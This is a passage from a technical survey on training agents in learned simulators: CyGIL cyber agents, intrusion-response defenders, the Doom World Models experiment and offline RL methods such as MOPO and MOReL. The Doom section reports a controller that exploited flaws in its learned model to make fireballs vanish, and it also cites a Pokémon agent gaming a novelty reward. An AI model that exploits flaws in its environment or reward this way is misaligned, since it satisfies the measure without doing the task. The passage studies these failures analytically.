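1. Train an agent in the emulator until its average return jumps by more than a set threshold, and record everything it does.
2. Count the log into a simulator, which takes a few seconds.
3. Train a new agent in the simulator until it stops improving.
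4. Transfer that agent to the emulator. If its return is high enough, stop.
5. Otherwise let it continue training in the emulator. After every four episodes, add the new data to the log, recount the simulator and train another agent there from scratch.

The first stage took 35.5 hours and 113 episodes with DQN. The average return rose from −912 to −0.9. A failed episode has a return of −80 or lower, so by then the agent must have been reaching the server fairly often. Its policy was still far from good, and its performance got worse again in later episodes.

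The first simulator was not sufficient. After 29 minutes of PPO training in it, the agent's average return was 26.5, and it did poorly in evaluation because it kept running into untried state-action pairs. The agent was still good enough to collect better data, and it ran in the emulator for 1.1 hours. After eight further episodes, the simulator was rebuilt from the updated counts. A C51 agent trained in it for four minutes reached a return of 92, then followed the optimal course in all 50 evaluation runs in the emulator.

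Eight episodes contain at most 640 steps, less than a tenth of the first log. They made such a difference because the transferred agent spent them near the best route, where the first log had little data. The agent had not yet learned that route, but the data already contained all the necessary steps, and training in the simulator combined them much faster than further training in the emulator would have.

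The default for untried actions teaches agents to avoid whatever the log does not contain, so the loop finds new routes only because the agent still explores when it returns to the emulator. If the first log led to a mediocre route, the loop could keep refining that route. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk of local optima. In their tests, agents escaped local optima through continued training in the emulator, but they describe their handling of local optima, their choice of algorithms and their rules for switching between the simulator and the emulator as heuristics. A later section covers the guarantees that exist for refitting a model on the new policy's data.

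How much time the loop saves depends on which figure for emulator-only training is used. The four stages take about 37 hours in total, almost all of it for the first log. That is 78% to 92% less than the 7 to 20 days cited for training in the emulator alone. But the 2021 paper that Li and colleagues cite for those figures gives a range of several hours to a few days, depending on the task and the algorithm. *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 96 hours for the emulator alone and about 38 hours for the loop. Using C51 instead of DQN to collect the first log reduced the loop's total to about 15 hours.

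### How far the tests reach

The trained agent succeeded in all 50 runs, so its true failure rate is probably below 6%. But every run used the same network and task, in the emulator that had supplied the log. The runs show that the table was accurate enough along the best route, without testing whether the emulator behaves like a working network with real users and defenders. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* calls the difference between an emulator and a real network the virtualisation gap, and it would remain even if the counts were perfect.

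This is still a stricter test than usual in the field. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) found that most work with network simulators evaluates agents only in the simulator. The researchers had a single emulated network and kept it for testing, to see how their agents performed on a network not used in training.

*Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, shows why a score from the simulator is not enough. It used the same network and task, with a log of 157,000 steps from both random play and DQN training. During collection, the episode limit varied between 80, 300 and 800 steps. The reward also varied. For example, rewarding the agent for reaching any new machine led it to discover more routes. Changing the reward does not harm the transition table, because the counts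 do not depend on the reward.

Every action in this version reduced the reward by 1, without the higher penalty. Agents trained with DQN, PPO and C51 all followed the best course in more than 50 evaluation episodes in the emulator. This agrees with the simplified example, in which a penalty of 1 is enough to make the agent avoid untried actions once the log contains a good route.

In the simulator, however, the scores of fully trained agents sometimes fluctuated. The log included crashes and resets of the virtual machines, which Li and colleagues had left in for realism. A sparse table can greatly overestimate the probability of a rare crash. One crash in five recorded tries becomes a probability of 20%, even if the true rate is one in a thousand. The agents had still learned the right policy, but the simulator made it look worse than it was. In the random MDPs, by contrast, the learned model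 made the chosen policy look too good. Li and colleagues conclude that one should also evaluate the policy in the emulator.

They also used the simulator to choose the episode limit. A limit somewhat below 80 steps shortened training, but with 20 steps the agent never settled on a good policy. The simplified calculation for random play is consistent with this. If every action worked, an agent acting at random would reach the server in 38% of 80-step episodes but in only about one in 900 episodes of 20 steps, so an untrained agent would almost never receive the reward.

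In the later paper on the loop, Li and colleagues call the earlier test results very limited and add tests on altered networks. They trained an agent in the simulator of the original network, then ran it in four variants of the emulated network. They changed the machines' addresses, changed their names and the order in which the agent discovered them, added and removed machines, and moved machines on the best route to other parts of the network. The agent completed the task in all ten runs on each variant. Its returns were slightly lower on the original network than on the variants, which Li and colleagues attribute to virtual machines that had become less stable after several hundred episodes of training.

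This required changing what the agent observes. The original encoding has one row per machine, so an extra machine or a different order of discovery produces an observation the agent has never seen, and the trained agent fails even if the same route is still open. The new encoding leaves out individual machines and records only which kinds of information the agent has found and whether its last action revealed anything new. The simulator still keeps the full observations and converts them to the new encoding for the agent. Training takes about 70% longer, though still less than an hour, and the agent can no longer choose a particular machine as its target.

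All four variants kept the weaknesses on the critical machines and the connections between those machines, so the same sequence of actions still worked. If an administrator repaired one of those weaknesses, the agent would need a different route, and the simulator would contain one only if the old log did.

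## Industrial intrusion response: observation tables from scripted attacks

CyGIL's developers counted transitions between observations because nobody could write down the full state of the network. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) instead defines a simplified state by hand, writes rules for how it changes, and estimates only the observation table from data, in order to train a defender for an industrial plant. The emulated plant has two water tanks, each with its own controller, and three supervisory machines from which operators monitor and adjust the controllers. An attacker already inside the company's office network tries to take over a supervisory machine and use it to disrupt a tank.

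Every 30 seconds, the defender can wait, reset one supervisory machine, reset one tank's controls, or reset everything. It sees only six packet counts from a monitor on the network switch: one for traffic between the parts of the network, one for each supervisory machine, and one for each controller. Ordinary users and operators also produce traffic, so a high count does not prove an attack.

### Rules written by hand

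In Le and Stadler's POMDP, each supervisory machine is at one of five stages, from undiscovered to ready for use against the tanks, and each tank is either normal or corrupted. The state also includes the attacker's last action. This gives 7,500 combinations, some of which cannot occur.

An attacker action moves a machine to the next stage, a reset returns it to the first, and only a machine at the last stage can corrupt a tank. The only random outcome is whether an attempt to break into a machine succeeds. The attacker follows a fixed strategy that depends on the state, so the attacker's behaviour is part of the transition table.

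A corrupted tank costs the defender 10 per period. A machine costs 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5 at the last three stages, respectively, and nothing at earlier stages. Resets cost 2 per machine and 3 per tank, so resetting everything costs 12.

### Counting with known attacker actions

Le and Stadler run the attacks themselves, so they know which action the attacker took in every period. They can group the packet counts by attacker action and estimate the probabilities with the usual fractions. They don't need expectation-maximisation, which is necessary when a log never reveals the state.

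Le and Stadler collected 40,000 periods, or 14 days of measurements. A full observation table would have needed a row for each of the 52,500 combinations of a state and a defender action. They estimate that each row would take about 2,000 observations, or roughly 100 million in total. At 30 seconds each, collecting them would take about 100 years.

They therefore assume that traffic depends only on the attacker's current action. There are 11 possible actions, including doing nothing, so an even split would give each action's row about 3,600 observations. All states with the same attacker action share a row, including rare states and states that never occurred during measurement.

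Even these rows are sparse if each exact combination of six packet counts is a separate entry. Grouping each count into just ten ranges would still leave a million combinations, most of which would never appear in the log. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026), a paper on a platform for similar experiments, uses two common remedies. One is to fit a smooth curve to the counts, and the other is to assume that the counts for different machines are independent once the state is known and multiply their probabilities. The second remedy can exaggerate the evidence when one burst of traffic affects several machines.

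### Tracking the attacker

The defender uses the table to update its belief about the hidden state. After taking action d and observing o, the new belief in state s' is proportional to

Ẑ(o|a') · Σ T(s'|s,d) · b(s),

where a' is the attacker action recorded in s', Ẑ is the estimated observation table, T is the transition table, b is the old belief, and the sum runs over all states s.

Updating thousands of probabilities at every training step would be slow, so Le and Stadler approximate the belief with 500 sample states, called particles. The share of particles in a state is its estimated probability. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, describe such a filter for CAGE-2, a simulated network of 11 machines that researchers use as a benchmark:

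1. Pick a particle at random from the previous set.
2. Put the simulator in that state, apply the defender's last action and let the simulated attacker act.
3. Keep the resulting state if the simulated observation matches the real one, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the new set is full.

This works in CAGE-2 because each machine gives one of only six readings. Six simulated packet counts would almost never match the real ones exactly, so the usual solution is to weight each particle by the probability of the real counts given that particle.

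For the plant, the policy receives a separate set of probabilities for each machine, each tank and the attacker's last action. This keeps the input small but loses the correlations between them. For example, if the attacker controls exactly one of two machines and either is equally likely, each machine has a 0.5 probability of being controlled. The input would be the same if the attacker were equally likely to control both machines or neither, although the best response might differ.

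### Training and results

Le and Stadler train this policy, called BF-PPO, with PPO, the algorithm CyGIL's developers also used. A training run has 50,000 simulated episodes of 100 periods and takes about an hour on a laptop processor. The same five million periods would take almost five years in the emulator. Le and Stadler also train policies that use the latest observation or the latest four instead of a belief.

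One of the two baselines is a PPO policy that sees the true state. The other resets a component when its expected cost under the belief exceeds a threshold based on the reset cost. This second baseline is fairly weak. If the threshold equals the reset cost of 2, the rule does not reset a machine that the attacker has certainly broken into but not yet explored, because its expected cost is 1.5. However, the machine adds another 1.5 in every period until it is reset.

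The evaluation used three attackers: an opportunistic one that takes the shortest route to a tank, an explorative one that gathers information first, and an adaptive one that avoids components the defender has recently reset. Le and Stadler present the costs only as plots, but the ranking is the same for all three:

| Comparison | In simulation | In emulation |
|---|---|---|
| BF-PPO and the policies without a belief | BF-PPO costs less | BF-PPO costs less |
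| BF-PPO and the policy that sees the state | Close | Close |
| BF-PPO and the threshold rule | BF-PPO costs less | Not reported |

The simulation plots show the logarithm of the cost, which makes large differences look smaller. Using four observations tended to work worse than using one, so a short history did not adequately replace a belief state.

BF-PPO performed worse in emulation than in simulation against the same attackers. Le and Stadler expected this because they had optimised the policy for a simplified model in which, for instance, both sides act at the same moment and every action takes effect immediately. The emulated tests used 20 episodes per attacker and took about 17 hours for each policy.

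### Earlier measurements on office networks

This method grew out of work at the same university on an emulated office network with 31 components. In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2022) trained a defender to decide when to block all outside access. They measured security alerts and login attempts over 11,000 periods of 30 seconds and estimated a separate distribution for each combination of intrusion start time and current time.

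That division leaves some distributions with very little data. Intrusions began with probability 0.2 per period and lasted about 22 periods. If every measured episode ran to the end, 11,000 periods would contain about 400 episodes, and the intrusion would start after period 20 in only about five of them. Hammar and Stadler tested these policies only in simulation, which used the same estimated distributions, so the tests could not reveal errors in those estimates.

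Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, pooled the data more heavily, using 21,000 periods to estimate how alerts and logins were distributed with and without an intrusion, for three attackers of increasing skill. The defender chose when to use each of up to three countermeasures. Its belief was a single number, the probability of an ongoing intrusion. Hammar and Stadler proved that under certain conditions the best policy acts whenever this number exceeds a threshold.

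Suppose an intrusion starts with probability 0.01 per period, and the defender sees an alert count that is ten times as likely during an intrusion as otherwise. That count raises the probability of an intrusion from 0.01 to 0.09, and a second one raises it to 0.53. This calculation treats the two counts as independent evidence. If one busy user caused both, the defender would count the same evidence twice.

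The trained policies prevented almost all intrusions and performed slightly worse in emulation than in simulation. However, each emulated evaluation had only five episodes, and a policy that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of getting through five episodes without a failure.

Hammar's 2024 thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, extends the approach to attackers who adapt to the defender. The later platform paper reports small gaps between simulation and emulation on four tasks, including when to replace compromised servers. For safety and operational reasons, Hammar did not test the policies on a production network.

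### A defender who acts differently

Le and Stadler measured the plant's traffic while a defender was also acting, but they do not say what policy the defender followed. The policy matters because resets change the traffic. For example, after a controller reset, the system has to send the controller's new address to the supervisory machines. The table has no separate rows for defender actions, so each row averages over whatever the defender was doing during measurement. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos describe the same problem for transition tables.

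Suppose every reset causes a burst of traffic, and the defender reset something in 5% of the periods in which the attacker did nothing. If nothing else caused bursts in those periods, the table's row for no attacker action gives a burst a probability of 0.05. Suppose the row for a scan gives it a probability of 0.8, and the defender currently puts the probability of a scan at 0.1. After a burst, the defender raises that probability to 0.64. But if it has just reset something, the burst would have happened with or without a scan, so the probability should stay at 0.1. A defender using this table could mistake the effects of its own reset for an attack and reset again.

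The defender would not learn to avoid this mistake by training in the simulator, because simulated traffic comes from the same table and does not depend on resets. The mistake would appear only in the emulator, where it would add to the gap between simulated and emulated costs. Le and Stadler do not measure how much of the gap it causes.

One remedy is to add the defender's action to the table. The table would then have 77 rows, and collecting 2,000 observations for each would take about 53 days. The defender would also have to try every action often enough during measurement, for example by choosing at random. A faster option is to measure again while the trained defender is running. Hammar's procedure and CyGIL's training loop both include a similar step for policies that do poorly in emulation.

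### An attacker who leaves the script

The trained defender can also fail if the attacker's behaviour changes, even when its own does not. If the attacker uses the same actions in a different order, the observation table may still be right, but the transition table is wrong. Every particle in the filter follows the scripted attacker. If the script never leads to some state, no particle reaches it, and the defender gives that state zero probability whatever the traffic looks like.

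If the attacker does something new, the observation table has no row for it. Le and Stadler varied the details of each attacker action during measurement, so the rows cover more than one version of each action. But all three attackers in the evaluation were also used in training, and even the adaptive one follows a rule built into the simulator. Le and Stadler state that they did not study generalisation to other attack types or system configurations.

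Hammar tested a small change of this kind on the office network. In emulation, intrusions started with probability 0.01 per period, while the simulator used other values. This noticeably changed the simulator's predicted performance, but the trained policies performed almost equally well in emulation. A wrong starting probability shifts the belief, but a few periods of strong evidence can outweigh that shift. The test did not change the traffic attacks produce.

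Larger changes in an attacker's behavior can worsen a defender's performance more. CAGE-2 has one attacker that goes straight for its target and another, called Meander, that explores the network first. A leading defender has a separate policy for each and chooses between them. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that when Meander acted more slowly, this defender chose the policy for the direct attacker and did very badly. It also reports that defenders trained against both attackers did slightly better against Meander than those trained against Meander alone.

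Learned policies can still adapt better than fixed rules. *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (2021) found that its learned defender was more robust to changes in attacker behaviour than predefined response plans. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* trained defenders in a simulator and tested them on 37 virtual machines against a separate automated attack tool. One defender consistently had lower total costs than a hand-written rule, which stopped the attacker but also reacted to every false alarm. Five human operators handled false alarms better than any of the programs and had the lowest costs overall.

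Training against varied attackers can help prepare a defender for unknown ones. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) samples different attacker starting points and network sizes, then tests defenders on unseen attackers and networks. Hammar instead lets a simulated attacker learn alongside the defender. This can uncover new strategies, but only ones that use actions already in the model.

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) handles new attacker actions by training attackers to use them, then retraining the defender against those attackers. To do this for the water plant, someone would first have to write a rule for how each new action changes the state and measure the traffic the action produces. At 2,000 observations per row, measuring each action would take about 17 hours.

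## A learned copy of Doom: success in the model, failure in the game

Counting transitions only works if the same situations recur, and two frames of a video game are almost never identical. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) therefore used a neural network instead of a table of counts. They trained the network on random play of the shooting game Doom, trained agents in the version of the game it predicted, and tested those agents in the real game. Some agents scored nearly perfectly in the model but did no better than random play in the real game.

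In the task, Take Cover, monsters along the far wall of a rectangular room shoot fireballs, and the player can only move left or right to avoid them. According to ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*, the documentation for the research version of Doom, more monsters appear as time passes. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps (about 60 seconds). The task counts as solved when the average total reward over 100 episodes exceeds 750.

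### A network in place of the table

The experiment had five steps:

1. Record 10,000 episodes of random play. These last about 210 steps on average, which gives roughly 2.1 million frames.
2. Train one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and redraw the frame from them.
3. Train a second network to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player dies, from the current numbers, the action and a memory of the episode so far.
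4. Train a controller on episodes generated by the second network.
5. Run the controller in the game.

The second network serves as the transition table. For any situation and action, it returns a probability distribution over the next compressed frame. The distribution is a mixture of five normal distributions with different centres, spreads and weights, so it can represent distinct outcomes, such as a monster shooting or not shooting. To generate an episode, the program draws the next frame from the mixture, feeds it back into the network and repeats. The network needs its memory because a single frame does not show which way a fireball is flying.

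The network extrapolates from similar situations where the logs have no data, whereas a table has empty rows that must be filled with a default. The network's output looks much the same whether the logs contain thousands of relevant frames or none.

The two networks have about 6 million adjustable weights, while the controller has only 1,088, one for each of the 64 numbers and each of the 1,024 values in the memory. The controller adds up its weighted inputs and moves left, stays put or moves right depending on the total. An evolutionary algorithm tries 64 sets of weights at a time, scores each on 16 generated episodes and shifts the search towards the most successful ones. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) state in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, a conference version of the paper, that they never trained the controller in the real game.

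### Sampling temperature

A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how often unlikely outcomes occur in the generated episodes. Ha and Schmidhuber took it from *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017), which used it to vary computer-generated sketches. The program divides the logarithms of the mixture weights by τ, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and multiplies the variances by τ. It samples from the distribution the network learned when τ = 1, and almost always picks the most likely outcome when τ is near 0.

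Suppose a monster shoots with probability 0.01 per step, and the mixture has one component for shooting and one for not shooting. Their weights are in the ratio 1 to 99, and a temperature of τ raises this ratio to the power 1/τ. At τ = 0.5, the monster shoots about once in 9,800 steps, or less than once in four full-length episodes. At τ = 0.1, it shoots once in 9 × 10^19 steps. The probability rises to 0.018 at τ = 1.15 and to 0.028 at τ = 1.3.

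Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran them for 100 episodes in the game. The table shows average survival in steps, with the spread between episodes after the ± sign.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
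| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

The scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so someone without access to the game would have chosen 0.1, the worst setting. Choosing a good temperature required test episodes in the game, even though the controller never trained there.

### Monsters that never shoot

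At temperature 0.1, the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the controller does. Almost every policy then survives to the end, so the evolutionary algorithm cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. This would explain why the resulting controller plays about as well as a random policy. Its average score is 17 steps lower, but if the random policy's score also comes from 100 episodes, the standard error of the difference is about 12 steps, so the gap could be due to chance.

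Ha and Schmidhuber saw a different failure in their first experiments, where the controller exploited the model. In some episodes, it moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting, and when a fireball started to form, it could move so that the fireball disappeared. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected AI behaviour, includes this as a case of an agent exploiting flaws in its environment rather than in its reward.

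Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually reaches situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller can also read the network's entire memory, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. The model's next frame depends on that memory, so a movement that changes the memory in the right way can remove a fireball in the model, whereas in the game it changes only the memory and the fireball stays.

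The score table cannot show how much exploitation occurred. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as a single model reversing the ranking of two policies, but the table gives each controller's score only in the model at its own temperature.

### Why some randomness helped

A higher temperature makes fireballs more common and their paths less predictable. It also makes tricks less reliable, because the same movements no longer lead to the same memory. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.15 increased the score in the game by 224 steps, about three standard errors. The paper does not report how much scores vary between training runs at the same temperature, so the best setting remains uncertain. Ha's guide to reproducing the work, *world models experiments* (2018), uses 1.25 and lists an expected average score above 900.

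At 1.3, the average in the game fell to 753. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that too much randomness makes the model too difficult to learn from. The agent sometimes dies in the model through bad luck, which makes it harder to tell which movements were good. The controller trained at 1.3 was also more cautious, and its scores varied much less between episodes.

Raising the temperature has a smoothing effect similar to lowering the discount factor in the random MDPs, and both apply equally to well-sampled and poorly sampled situations. But temperature mainly reweights and widens outcomes that the network already predicts. A temperature of 1.15 raises an outcome's weight from one in a million to only about six in a million.

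*Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) tried another remedy on the same task. It switched off random parts of the prediction network to produce many different models, so that a controller could not rely on the flaws of one. Its controllers scored lower in the game than Ha and Schmidhuber's did with temperature. However, the method also works with networks that do not output a probability distribution, where temperature is hard to apply.

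### How much the random log was to blame

All five temperatures used the same random log, and one of them produced a controller that averaged 1,092 steps, so the log was good enough to solve the task. It also contained plenty of fireballs, since almost every random episode ends with the player's death. At temperature 0.1, the monsters stopped shooting because of how the program sampled from the network.

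Some other errors come from the model's design. The program counts the player as dead only when the network gives death a probability above 50%, because Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than sampling such a rare event. If ten steps each carried a 10% risk of death, a player would survive all ten 35% of the time in reality but every time in the model. The compression network drew the brick pattern on the side walls in detail but often got the number of monsters wrong. More random episodes might not have fixed this, because the network learned to reproduce pixels whether or not they mattered for survival.

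The model's errors late in an episode probably arise because the log has little data on the later stages, when the room contains more monsters. Random episodes last 210 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 108. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most 4% of them can last 750 steps, and at most 1.5% can last 1,092.

Either cause could explain the disappearing fireballs. Training the same networks on a different log could show which one does, but the experiment used only one log.

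### Collecting new data for harder tasks

Take Cover needed only one round of data collection and training, but Ha and Schmidhuber expected random play not to be enough for harder tasks, where an agent reaches some situations only after it has learned to act well. For such tasks they proposed a loop like the one CyGIL's developers later used, in which the trained controller collects new episodes for retraining the model.

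They also suggested rewarding the controller for reaching situations that the network predicts badly, so that it collects data there. This can go wrong when something is unpredictable by nature. Dharna and colleagues describe a Pokémon agent that earned rewards for new screens and stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing slightly different images. In Take Cover, a controller could similarly earn rewards by watching monsters shoot at random. A network retrained on new episodes may also forget what it learned from old ones.

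### How later game models got their data

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, built GameNGen, a model that generates a playable version of Doom at 20 frames per second. They trained it on recordings of an agent's whole training history, from nearly random play to skilled play. For comparison, they trained a second model on random play and tested both models on recordings of human players.

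The table gives the similarity between predicted and real frames in decibels. A gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared pixel error.

| Predicted frame | Agent's log | Random log |
|---|---|---|
| Next frame | 25.06 | 24.42 |
| After 3 seconds, all recordings | 19.02 | 16.84 |
| After 3 seconds, near the starting position | 20.94 | 20.20 |
| After 3 seconds, at medium distance | 20.21 | 16.50 |
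| After 3 seconds, far away | 17.51 | 15.39 |

The model trained on random play did almost as well near the start, where random play supplies plenty of data. At medium distance, its squared error was more than twice that of the model trained on the agent's play. Both models did worst far from the start, which even the trained agent seldom explored. One would expect this pattern from the combination lock, but the test measured image quality, and no policy was trained in either model.

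The agent's log also introduced an error that random play would avoid. If a player shoots repeatedly, GameNGen may make an enemy appear, because the recorded agent usually shot when enemies were present. The model's input covers only about three seconds of history, so shooting serves as evidence that an enemy is nearby. This is the confounding described in the section on hidden states.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap used 2,541 hours of recorded human play to build a model of Minecraft, then trained their agent, Dreamer 4, entirely inside it. One goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Random play would almost never find one.

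Half of the training data showed players completing one of the chosen tasks, but Hafner and colleagues left this half out when training the model's predictions. If players win half their fights and the selected recordings contain only the wins, a model trained on them would predict that every fight succeeds. They also penalised the agent for departing from a policy that imitates the human players, which helps keep it in situations the log covers. In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Training inside the model gave better results than imitation alone, especially for the harder goals.

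Recordings of human play have gaps too. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) reports that players spend much of their time in the same places and miss parts of the map. It selects about a day of play from a year of recordings to cover the map more evenly. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) instead combines random play with data from an agent that seeks out new screens. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) often switches between random, expert and other automated policies within a single episode.

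Random play can be a better source of data than skilled play. In a small maze where episodes could start in any state, *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) found that random actions gave the best model. Near-expert policies needed much more data because they seldom tried other actions. Random actions were less effective in a harder object-pushing task.

### Repairing a model with preferences

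One can improve the model without collecting new episodes by asking people which of its predictions look wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes this as an alternative to penalising uncertain predictions, the approach in the next section. A person sees two predicted transitions and picks the more realistic one. If the model gives the chosen transition a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8, the predicted probability of this choice is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2. Training then adjusts the model to raise that probability.

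The question has to be about realism rather than success. A person who is asked which of two maze runs is better might choose the faster one, even if it goes through a wall, and that choice would reinforce the error.

Learning a model from scratch in this way took about a million answers to match the accuracy that 1,000 recorded transitions provided. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. RENEW trains three models and uses most of its questions on situations where their predictions differ. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. In the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, while evenly spread questions made it worse. On two simple control tasks with continuous states, however, evenly spread questions worked better when each answer compared only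 two predictions.

All the answers came from a program with access to the true transitions, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when people give the answers and make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty but did not test whether policies trained in the repaired models performed better in the real environment.

In the Doom model, a person could easily spot a fireball vanishing in mid-air. The monsters that never shoot would be harder to catch, because RENEW's questions compare single transitions, and a monster not shooting for one step looks realistic.

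## Robot benchmarks with random-policy data: penalising the unfamiliar

The Doom experiment had only one log, so it could not show how much of the trouble came from random play. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, published benchmark logs that allow this comparison. Three of their simulated robots, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half cheetah" with one front and one back leg, have to run forward as fast as possible for up to 1,000 steps. Each robot has several logs, which differ mainly in the policy that chose the actions:

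| Log | Logging policy | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A neural network with random initial weights | 1 million |
| Medium | A partly trained policy | 1 million |
| Medium-replay | All policies that occurred while training the medium one | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Medium-expert | Half medium, half expert | 2 million |

The medium and expert policies come from SAC, a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of its value. According to *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the medium policy achieves about a third of the expert's performance.

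Returns differ widely between robots, so Fu and colleagues convert them to a normalised score:

score = 100 · (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

The benchmark scales returns so that uniformly random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100. For the half cheetah, *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) lists reference returns of −280 for random actions and 12,135 for the expert, so a policy with a return of 4,115 scores 35.4.

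### Where several models disagree

As in Doom, the same state almost never recurs exactly, so visit counts cannot be used to find where a robot's log has little data. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same log from different random starting weights. The networks learn to make similar predictions where data is plentiful, but their predictions may differ where it is sparse.

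Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, measured this on a choice between two actions, one of which never occurred in the log. The networks' reward estimates varied about ten times as much for the missing action as for the recorded one. But agreement does not prove a prediction is right, since all the networks can make the same mistake.

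Pessimistic methods use such a warning sign to lower the value of unfamiliar states and actions. The 2026 overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still explains the idea through two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL.

### MOPO: a penalty on the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward in the learned model by

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ · u(s,a),

where u(s,a) estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method works as follows:

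1. Train seven networks on the log, each of which predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward. Keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions.
2. Pick a state from the log and follow the current policy in the model for a few steps (one or five in the D4RL tests), using a randomly chosen network for each step.
3. Subtract the penalty from each predicted reward. For u, take the largest spread that any of the five networks predicts for the next state and reward.
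4. Update the policy with SAC, on a mixture of 5% real and 95% simulated transitions, and return to step 2.

The theory behind MOPO assumes that u(s,a) is at least as large as the total variation distance between the true and estimated next-state distributions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy π's value in the unpenalised model, Ĵ(π), then differs from its real value, J(π), by at most λE(π), where λ = γ/(1−γ) and E(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along π's path in the model. The proof considers running π in the model for j steps and then switching to the real system. Switching one step later changes only one transition, and values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the expected return changes by at most γ^(j+1)/(1−γ) times the average u at that step. Summing these changes over all j gives the bound.

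The penalised value J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λE(π) can therefore never exceed the real value. If π̂ is the best policy in the penalised model, then for every policy π

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λE(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λE(π).

This bound depends only on the model's errors along π's path, whereas the bound for the plug-in method also has a term for the model's overestimate of the trained policy. For γ = 0.99 and an average error of 0.001 along the path of a good policy π, E(π) is 0.1 and the trained policy loses at most 19.8 out of 100 compared with π. π can also be the logging policy, whose path the model should predict well. The trained policy is then at worst slightly inferior to the logging policy, which is a weak guarantee if the logging policy is random.

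Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the u in step 3 does not satisfy the theory's assumption, so they choose λ by trial. The predicted spread also includes real randomness, so a worn pump that fails one day in five would incur a penalty even after a million recorded tries. Fu and colleagues note that D4RL does not cover random environments in depth, so it hardly tests this problem.

The penalty mattered most when the task changed. Yu and colleagues took a log of a half cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. MOPO reached a return of 4,017, compared with 3,577 when the penalty was based on disagreement between the networks and −981 without a penalty. On the half cheetah's medium-replay log, where the task was unchanged, MOPO did equally well with and without the penalty.

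### MOReL: a state with no way out

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a sharp cut-off instead:

1. Train four networks to predict how the state changes.
2. For a state-action pair, measure the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If it exceeds a threshold, treat the pair as unknown.
3. Add a state called HALT to the model. Every unknown pair leads to HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a large negative reward at each step.
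4. Train a policy in this model, optionally starting from an imitation of the logging policy.

Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. Suppose two unfamiliar steps, each with a penalty of 3, lead to a gait that earns 1 more per step for the next 90 steps. Under MOPO, the extra reward would outweigh the total penalty of 6, while MOReL would send the agent to HALT.

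The negative reward in HALT prevents the behaviour described for CyGIL, where an agent that expects to lose reward prefers to end the episode. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cuts off simulated runs this way, but gives zero reward afterwards. This discourages unfamiliar actions only if the agent would otherwise expect a positive return.

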